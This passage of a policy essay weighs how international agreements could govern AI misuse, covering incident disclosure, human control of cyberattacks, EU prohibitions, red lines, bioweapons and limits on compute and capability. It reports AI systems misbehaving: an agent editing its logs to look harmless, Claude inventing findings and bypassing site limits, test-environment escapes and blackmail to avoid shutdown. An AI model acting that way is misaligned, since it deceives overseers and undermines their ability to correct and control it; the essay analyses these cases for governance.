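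Due diligence also depends on knowledge, and a company can learn of an incident late even when it is looking for one. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. In August it discovered a fourth, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts it had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The American government could not have acted in January on an incident that Anthropic itself did not know about. A duty that begins only with knowledge also gives governments some reason not to ask their companies many questions.

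Governments now know about the general risk, if not about each incident. According to IANS, the October disclosures prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped giving its models live web access in internal evaluations. In response to its own case, AISI now requires a reason for giving an agent internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a test. It admitted that it had relied for too long on an earlier judgment that open access was safe enough.

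States could turn precautions like these into a standard of reasonable care and require their developers to meet it. A victim would then have to show only that a government had failed to impose or enforce the standard, not that it had ordered the attack. The United States and China have the leading developers, so they would carry most of the burden and have the most reason to resist a binding standard.

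### Reserving some attacks for human decision

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

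Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems, or on its strategically important infrastructure. She worries that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country under attack might not be able to tell this from a deliberate order.

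Jiang proposes that AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants protections for infrastructure such as energy, finance and health care, and a military hotline for AI incidents. He asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries cannot use the term to justify different degrees of autonomy, already a problem in talks on autonomous weapons. He worries that a defensive AI system might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other side might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate.

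A government whose agent attacked without orders can use that fact as a defense under a treaty that forbids intentional damage, but under a treaty that reserves the decision to attack for humans, it would be admitting a violation. A general who deliberately orders an attack on nuclear command systems would comply with the human-decision rule, though he might break the ban on force. The human-decision rule would encourage governments to keep better control of their agents, but it would also discourage them from admitting an accident when an admission could prevent a war.

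A ban on all cyberattacks against nuclear command systems, whether a person or an AI decides to launch them, would avoid that problem. It would name a protected target, as the UN norm on emergency response teams does, and the victim would not have to find out how the attacker made its decision. Armed forces may refuse to give up the option of attacking these systems. They may also want to keep spying on them, and an intruder who is only copying data can look much like one who is preparing an attack.

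### How could another state tell whether a human decided?

The victim of a cyberattack can sometimes tell that software carried it out. Anthropic pointed to sustained rates of several operations per second, which no human team could have managed. But a person may still have approved an attack that runs at that speed. In one sequence from the espionage campaign, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. That kind of approval may leave no trace on the victim's network.

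Anthropic knew about the approvals because the hackers were using its service. An army that runs its own model on its own computers would leave no such record with an outside company. It could show the other government its internal logs, but these might reveal its methods, and it could have added an approval to them afterwards. An agent's own account is not reliable either. Claude overstated its findings during the espionage campaign and sometimes invented them. One agent in the British tests edited its earlier activity to look harmless when challenged.

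A genuine approval also proves little about human judgment, as the false report about the Chinese cargo ship showed. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI can likewise give leaders false confidence in the information they use to make nuclear decisions.

The United States and China have not tried to solve this. According to the Chinese account of their September 2026 summit, quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026), they affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan notes that the arrangements had no enforcement or verification, and she regards them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) also includes the difficulty of international verification among five principles for using AI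 in nuclear forces.

Outside reviewers could help after a serious accident. AISI said it intended to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, review its case. Two rival armed forces would find it much harder to agree on a reviewer and would be unlikely to hand over complete transcripts, but they might show selected parts to a neutral expert.

A treaty could also presume that a state decided on any attack by its own agents unless it quickly stops the agent, explains how to remove it and helps repair the damage. The victim could observe whether the state did these things without seeing anyone's logs. But a state that ordered an attack could still escape the presumption by taking these steps after it got what it wanted and apologising for an accident.

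## How could an agreement define the misuse of an AI model?

States could define the misuse of an AI model by what a user does with it, what the model can do, what harm results, or what its developer failed to prevent. Each definition needs different evidence, much of which only the developer holds. National rules on AI mostly forbid particular uses, while campaigners for an international agreement focus on dangerous capabilities, which few laws cover.

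### Four things a ban could name

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to make a flu virus spread more easily, and it gives him detailed help. A company in another country runs the chatbot. Months later, people in a third country fall ill.

| What the ban names | What would break it here | Evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's conduct | Seeking help to make a weapon | His requests, purchases and plans | The developer, and the police where he lives |
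| The model's capability | Offering a model that can give such help | Results of tests on the model | The developer, and sometimes a government institute |
| The harm | The outbreak | Patients and samples of the virus | Health authorities where people fell ill |
| The developer's failure | Running the model without adequate safeguards | Safety tests, internal decisions and earlier warnings | The developer, and any regulator that can see its files |

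A ban on the user's conduct works like ordinary criminal law. Prosecutors would have to prove what the user intended, because a vaccine researcher might ask some of the same questions. They would also need the company's records, which are abroad. If the user had downloaded the model's weights and run the model on his own computer, the company would have no record of his requests.

A ban on a model's capability would apply whatever the user's intentions, and testers can look for the capability before anyone misuses it. But the ban would also deny the model's help to a vaccine researcher. If the agreement instead bans causing a harm, such as an outbreak, the affected country has the patients and the virus, but its doctors may never learn that a chatbot was involved. A ban on a developer's failure to prevent misuse needs a standard of care, because a company may test its model for a month and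 still miss the problem. The company also has good reason to withhold the files that show what it knew.

Since neither the man nor the company is a state, the agreement would have to require governments to forbid the conduct under their own laws, as the cybercrime treaties do.

### What twenty jurisdictions forbid

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts existing bans in the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. None of these has a company at the frontier of AI development, so the study leaves out the United States and China. Five researchers read laws, official guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026. They used an AI model to help find relevant passages, checked each passage against the original text, and asked outside experts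 to verify the results.

They found 127 prohibitions aimed at general-purpose AI. Of these, 90 forbid a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the bans on uses are legally binding, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. Ten of the 24 capability bans come from the United Arab Emirates, mostly from ethics principles and similar advisory texts.

Legislators probably prefer to ban uses because they can build on existing law. Most countries already forbid sexual images of children, for example, so they only have to extend the offence to images that a model generates. By contrast, no older law limits how much information about viruses a piece of software may contain. Schwab and colleagues found that bans are most common where criminal law or online safety rules already covered the conduct.

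The developer's failure to prevent misuse is not one of the study's three kinds of prohibition, but the researchers separately counted 136 provisions on testing AI. Only six are in binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's AI law, require the company that built a model to test it. Ninety of the 136 provisions allow the organisation responsible for a model or system to check it itself.

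Fifty-six percent of the bans do not specify how anyone would detect a breach. The share is higher among absolute prohibitions, which allow no exceptions: 27 of the 39 name no method of detection. A rival state would have little reason to trust a treaty modeled on these absolute prohibitions if nobody is looking for violations.

The study also found little that negotiators could copy for the gravest kinds of misuse. It identified one prohibition concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive cyber capabilities. The study counted only rules aimed at AI, so it left out general laws against biological weapons, which would still apply to someone in the other jurisdictions who used AI to make anthrax. It also excluded defence and national security, where governments may have rules that they do not publish.

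Even jurisdictions that address the same danger describe it differently. To prevent loss of control, an Emirati text forbids AI from autonomously hurting or deceiving people, New South Wales limits self-replication and asks for an off switch, and India calls for human approval of critical actions. The EU's voluntary code directs developers not to proceed under certain conditions. No two of these share a threshold, and none of the 127 prohibitions defines a capability level at which it takes effect.

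### The EU's prohibited practices

The EU has the most detailed binding list. Article 5 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, forbids companies and authorities to sell or use AI for certain practices, including:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to the same effect
- scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to what they did
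- collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build a database
- inferring people's political opinions or religion from biometric data
- identifying people by their faces in public in real time for police work, with exceptions.

The EU AI Act's prohibitions mainly ban uses, and several contain a threshold. Suppose a gambling app uses AI to detect when each customer is lonely and offers a free bet at that moment. Whether the company has broken the law depends partly on whether the harm is "significant", which the Act does not quantify. The exceptions also require judgement. Police may scan faces in a crowd to find a kidnapped child or prevent a terrorist attack, so somebody must decide what counts as a terrorist threat. Schwab and colleagues classify 90 percent of the EU's prohibitions as conditional.

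EU members can accept such wording because the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the matter if, for example, France and Hungary read "significant" differently. The United States and China share no such court, so each would interpret the word for itself.

The Act also excludes AI systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service may therefore scan a crowd for foreign agents in ways that Article 5 forbids for an ordinary police force. A treaty with this exclusion would have the same gap as a reporting duty that omits military incidents.

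### Red lines for every state

On 22 September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for international bans on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, according to The Standard's *Scientists urge global AI red lines as leaders gather at UN*. Their Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on such bans by the end of 2026 and make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Governments had not done so by early December 2026.

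The appeal left the choice of red lines to governments, but its organisers have suggested some. According to CoinGeek, the examples on the campaign's website include social scoring, mass surveillance and the uncontrolled release of cyber agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. Schwab and colleagues report that the campaign's workshops converged on six areas: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber capabilities and lethal autonomous weapons. Surveillance is not among the six, although the largest group of binding AI bans in their study targets it.

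Volker Türk (2026), the UN human rights chief, made a similar appeal a year later in *HRC 63*, a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September. He asked the countries that host AI companies or supply them to unite around "agreed red lines" and called for independent verification. He did not list the lines, but he said AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. Farge, in *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose 'existential risk'*, reports that Türk's office gave disruptions to services, communications and democratic systems as examples of AI's risks. These disruptions are harms, so a drafter would still have to decide whose conduct to forbid.

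A useful test of any red line is whether two rival governments would reach the same verdict on the same facts.

| Proposed red line | Facts that both governments accept | Would they agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | A city refuses a woman a loan because software flagged her for joining protests | Unlikely, because one may call it a credit check |
| Mass surveillance | Cameras identify everyone in a square while police look for one suspect | Unlikely, because each may think its own police had a good reason |
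| Mass manipulation | A state broadcaster publishes thousands of AI-written posts before a foreign election | No, because states already disagree about whether content can be an attack |
| Uncontrolled release of cyber agents | A company publishes a coding model that can also find flaws in power station software | Doubtful, because the model has ordinary uses |
| AI-generated sexual images of children | A model produces such an image when a user asks | Usually, because both can look at the image |
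| Escape from a test environment | An agent reaches real websites because engineers left a connection open | Doubtful, because the engineers opened the door |
| Blackmail to avoid being turned off | A model threatens an engineer in a test staged to provoke this | On the transcript, yes, but perhaps not on whether a staged threat counts |

Independent verification would help governments establish what happened, but it would help much less in deciding whether that broke the agreement. An inspector could count the faces that the cameras scanned and still be unable to say whether the number amounts to "mass" surveillance. A prohibited image of a child is easier to judge because both governments can see the image itself.

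Türk was more specific a week later. In an open letter described in Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), he asked states with frontier AI companies to make them report serious incidents, verify what their models can do, and require them to check their effects on human rights. He also wanted the United States and China to align their rules so that companies would not benefit from the weaker set. These duties concern the developer's precautions. A rival could check whether a government had passed such a law but would find it harder to learn whether officials enforced it.

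### Biological weapons

The existing ban on biological weapons fits AI models badly, even though these weapons look like the easiest case for a red line because almost every state has already renounced them. The Biological Weapons Convention bans agents according to their purpose, so a government that makes a virus as a weapon breaks it whether or not AI helped. Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025) conclude in *The INTENT Framework* that this definition can adapt to future technology, which is true for the weapons themselves. But a company that offers a model for medical research has a peaceful purpose, even if the model later helps a stranger make a weapon.

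That gap is the basis of the argument for an agreement specific to AI. Chan warns in *AI risks from non-state actors* that models without sufficient safeguards can help people with little training obtain materials and make a dangerous agent. Specialised tools for designing proteins or viruses could also help someone make a pathogen deadlier or more contagious. A careful developer cannot prevent this alone, because users can turn to a less careful one in another country. Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute, adds that the convention lacks resources, that past violations went unpunished, and that openly published biological models pose a risk to every state.

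Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, argues that calls for such an agreement are disconnected from reality. In his view, an agreement requires states to perceive the same threat, agree that they must address it, and keep the number of negotiators small. The Cuban Missile Crisis gave American and Soviet leaders a common fear of nuclear war, but he sees no equivalent for AI. He thinks China and Russia are unwilling to discuss the risks seriously, and that China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down.

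Lewis's other objections concern the weapons themselves. The equipment for making them has too many innocent uses, and negotiators once considered restrictions on breweries. Such activity is also hard to verify from a distance. Lewis gives the example of the pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that the United States bombed in 1998 after misreading soil samples and satellite images, although the American suspicion at the time concerned chemical weapons. He also argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they may infect the attacker, and that AI does not change this. He would ask what should be added to existing agreements, such as the convention.

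Lewis's August 2026 account of China is already somewhat out of date, since Beijing agreed to an AI incident channel with Washington the following month. His claim about use is also too strong, because he counts only attacks on a salad bar and a subway car. Japan's army spread plague in China during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001. The risk of infection may deter a government more than a small group whose members expect to die. Chan also thinks that AI could help attackers spread a pathogen, which Lewis expects to remain difficult. Neither offers experimental evidence on this point, and the need for a new agreement depends heavily on it.

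Lewis is more persuasive about verification, but his alternative has the same problem. The convention still has no inspectors, and by his own reasoning its large membership makes agreement on adding them less likely. But in September 2025 President Trump proposed at the UN using AI to verify compliance with the convention, and Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, saw an opportunity for its members.

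Rival states could still disagree about what an AI rule forbids. According to Lewis, American researchers used AI in August 2026 to design viruses that attack bacteria such as *E. coli*. The United States could call this medicine, while China could point out that a model able to design one kind of virus might design another. Banning models that can design viruses would stop the research, and banning only the design of harmful viruses would again require the states to judge a design's purpose.

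A narrower rule could forbid companies from offering the public a model that gives instructions for making any of a list of known pathogens. American and Chinese testers could question each other's chatbots over the internet, without visiting a laboratory. They would need to keep the questions and answers secret, since a detailed answer would itself be dangerous. The rule would miss new pathogens. It would also do little about models with published weights, because users can retrain them to remove their refusals.

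### Rules for non-state users only

American and Chinese authors from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have proposed narrowing the problem in a different way, by concentrating on terrorists, criminals and other users outside government. Chan, one of the Americans, suggests that the two countries adopt common safety guidelines for what models may tell users about cyberattacks and about chemical and biological weapons. He also wants them to share information about people who try to misuse models, including examples of their requests, and to open an emergency line. If an attacker made an operation look as if it came from one of the two countries, the governments could use the line to find out who was responsible.

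Qi Haotian, writing on the Chinese side, accepts most of this but wants to start with small steps on specific dangers, such as hacking hospitals or designing pathogens. He does not want safety rules to keep poorer countries from using AI. Zheng Lefeng compares the task to keeping nuclear weapons from terrorists. Governments did that partly by controlling scarce materials, which is hardly possible with software that anyone can copy. He therefore proposes that China and the United States agree on red lines for the most dangerous uses and then take them to the UN.

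According to Zheng, both governments might accept this because the objective "is not to constrain each other's AI development" but to restrict what non-state actors can obtain. Neither government would have to reveal what its armed forces do with AI or stop doing it. If an agreement applied only to non-state users, a criminal who used a model to break into a foreign power company could breach it, but a Chinese or American intelligence officer who sent the same commands would not.

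The boundary is also hard to apply. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic believed that the Chinese state had sponsored the hackers. If China called them private criminals, the agreement would oblige it to help find them. If it refused, the Americans would suspect that the hackers worked for the state, but the agreement would give them no way to prove it. Qi himself warns that companies, researchers and software developers often stand between the state and private users.

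The United States and China do not agree on who is a terrorist. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, from one of its terrorism lists, but China still considers it a terrorist organisation. If China asked for the chatbot conversations of a Uyghur exile in Virginia, American officials might see the request as political persecution. The governments could limit the exchange to attempts to build weapons or damage infrastructure, but they would still have to trust each other's descriptions of what the person had tried to do.

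Common safeguards would hinder some state hackers too, because a chatbot can refuse to help with an intrusion no matter who asks. The espionage group used a commercial service, so better safeguards might have stopped it. A well-equipped intelligence service could avoid such safeguards by running its own model. Michael O'Hanlon, the other American author, doubts that measures against private users will be enough while the major powers deploy the same technologies against one another.

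### A limit on training computation

States could forbid a measurable act, such as training a model with more than a set number of computing operations, instead of defining misuse. An inspector would not need to know who will use the model or why.

Some laws already contain such numbers, although they only trigger duties. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, but the developer may dispute this. South Korea and California both use 10^26, but South Korea also requires that the model be state of the art and meet a test of severity. A 2023 American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

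*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines a treaty that would turn such a number into a prohibition for NATO's members and China. The treaty follows a 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, which would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations. That limit is a tenth of the EU's figure and a hundredth of South Korea's.

Two rivals could apply this rule to the same facts and usually agree. Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, but in practice the chips average 40 percent of that speed:

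20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 operations.

The run is above the EU's figure and below South Korea's. If a foreign inspector knew the number of chips and the dates but had to guess the average speed, the guess would matter little here, because the total would pass 10^26 only if the chips averaged more than 64 percent of their maximum speed. The drafters would still have to specify which operations count, because a company might otherwise leave out failed experiments or split one long run into several short ones.

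A limit on computation becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Finke points out that AI would continue to advance under such a limit because developers would find better algorithms and training data. Suppose states set the limit at 10^26 and better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, a rate chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Years after signing | Operations needed for an ability that first took 10^26 | What a run at the limit is worth, in operations at the signing date |
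|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^26 |
| 4 | 6.25 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^27 |

If algorithms became twice as efficient each year, a company could obey the treaty and, after four years, build a model that would have required 16 times the permitted computation when states signed it. With a threefold improvement each year, the factor would be 81.

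States could lower the limit each year to compensate, but they would first have to agree on how fast algorithms are improving, and the companies that know most about this treat it as a trade secret. Finke focuses instead on when to raise the limit, and recommends that a new organisation set the conditions for doing so after a fixed period. Finke also notes that conditions that are easy to verify often measure danger less accurately. The limit itself has the same weakness, because a specialised biological model may need far less computation than a chatbot but give more help to someone designing a virus.

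The choice of number would also favour one side. Finke assumes American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a limit just above what Chinese companies have used might at first restrain only American companies. Lewis says China proposed thresholds in talks on conventional weapons that covered American weapons but not its own. He also doubts that anyone can yet set lasting thresholds for AI.

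A limit on training would not prevent misuse of models that already exist. The man who wanted a more contagious flu virus could use any older model that was good enough. But a training limit would apply equally to companies and armies, unlike an agreement that covers only non-state users.

### A limit on capability

To avoid the drift, states could base the limit on what a model can do. Testers might give 100 people without scientific training a harmless laboratory task that resembles part of making a weapon. Half would have the model's help and half would have only the internet. Comparing the two groups would measure how much the model adds to what people can already do. Schwab and colleagues found this kind of experiment in only two of the documents they studied.

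Suppose the treaty forbids any model that raises the success rate by more than ten percentage points. Five of the 50 people without the model complete the task, compared with 12 of the 50 with it, a rise of 14 points. The developer's government could fairly object that chance might explain the result. With groups this small, the true effect could plausibly be anything from zero to 28 points. Testers could reduce the margin of error to about three points with a thousand people in each group, but the test would take much longer and cost far more.

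The comparison would also change over time. As better models spread across the internet, the second group would get more help. A new model might then add only five points and pass, even if it were more dangerous than any model that existed when states signed the treaty.
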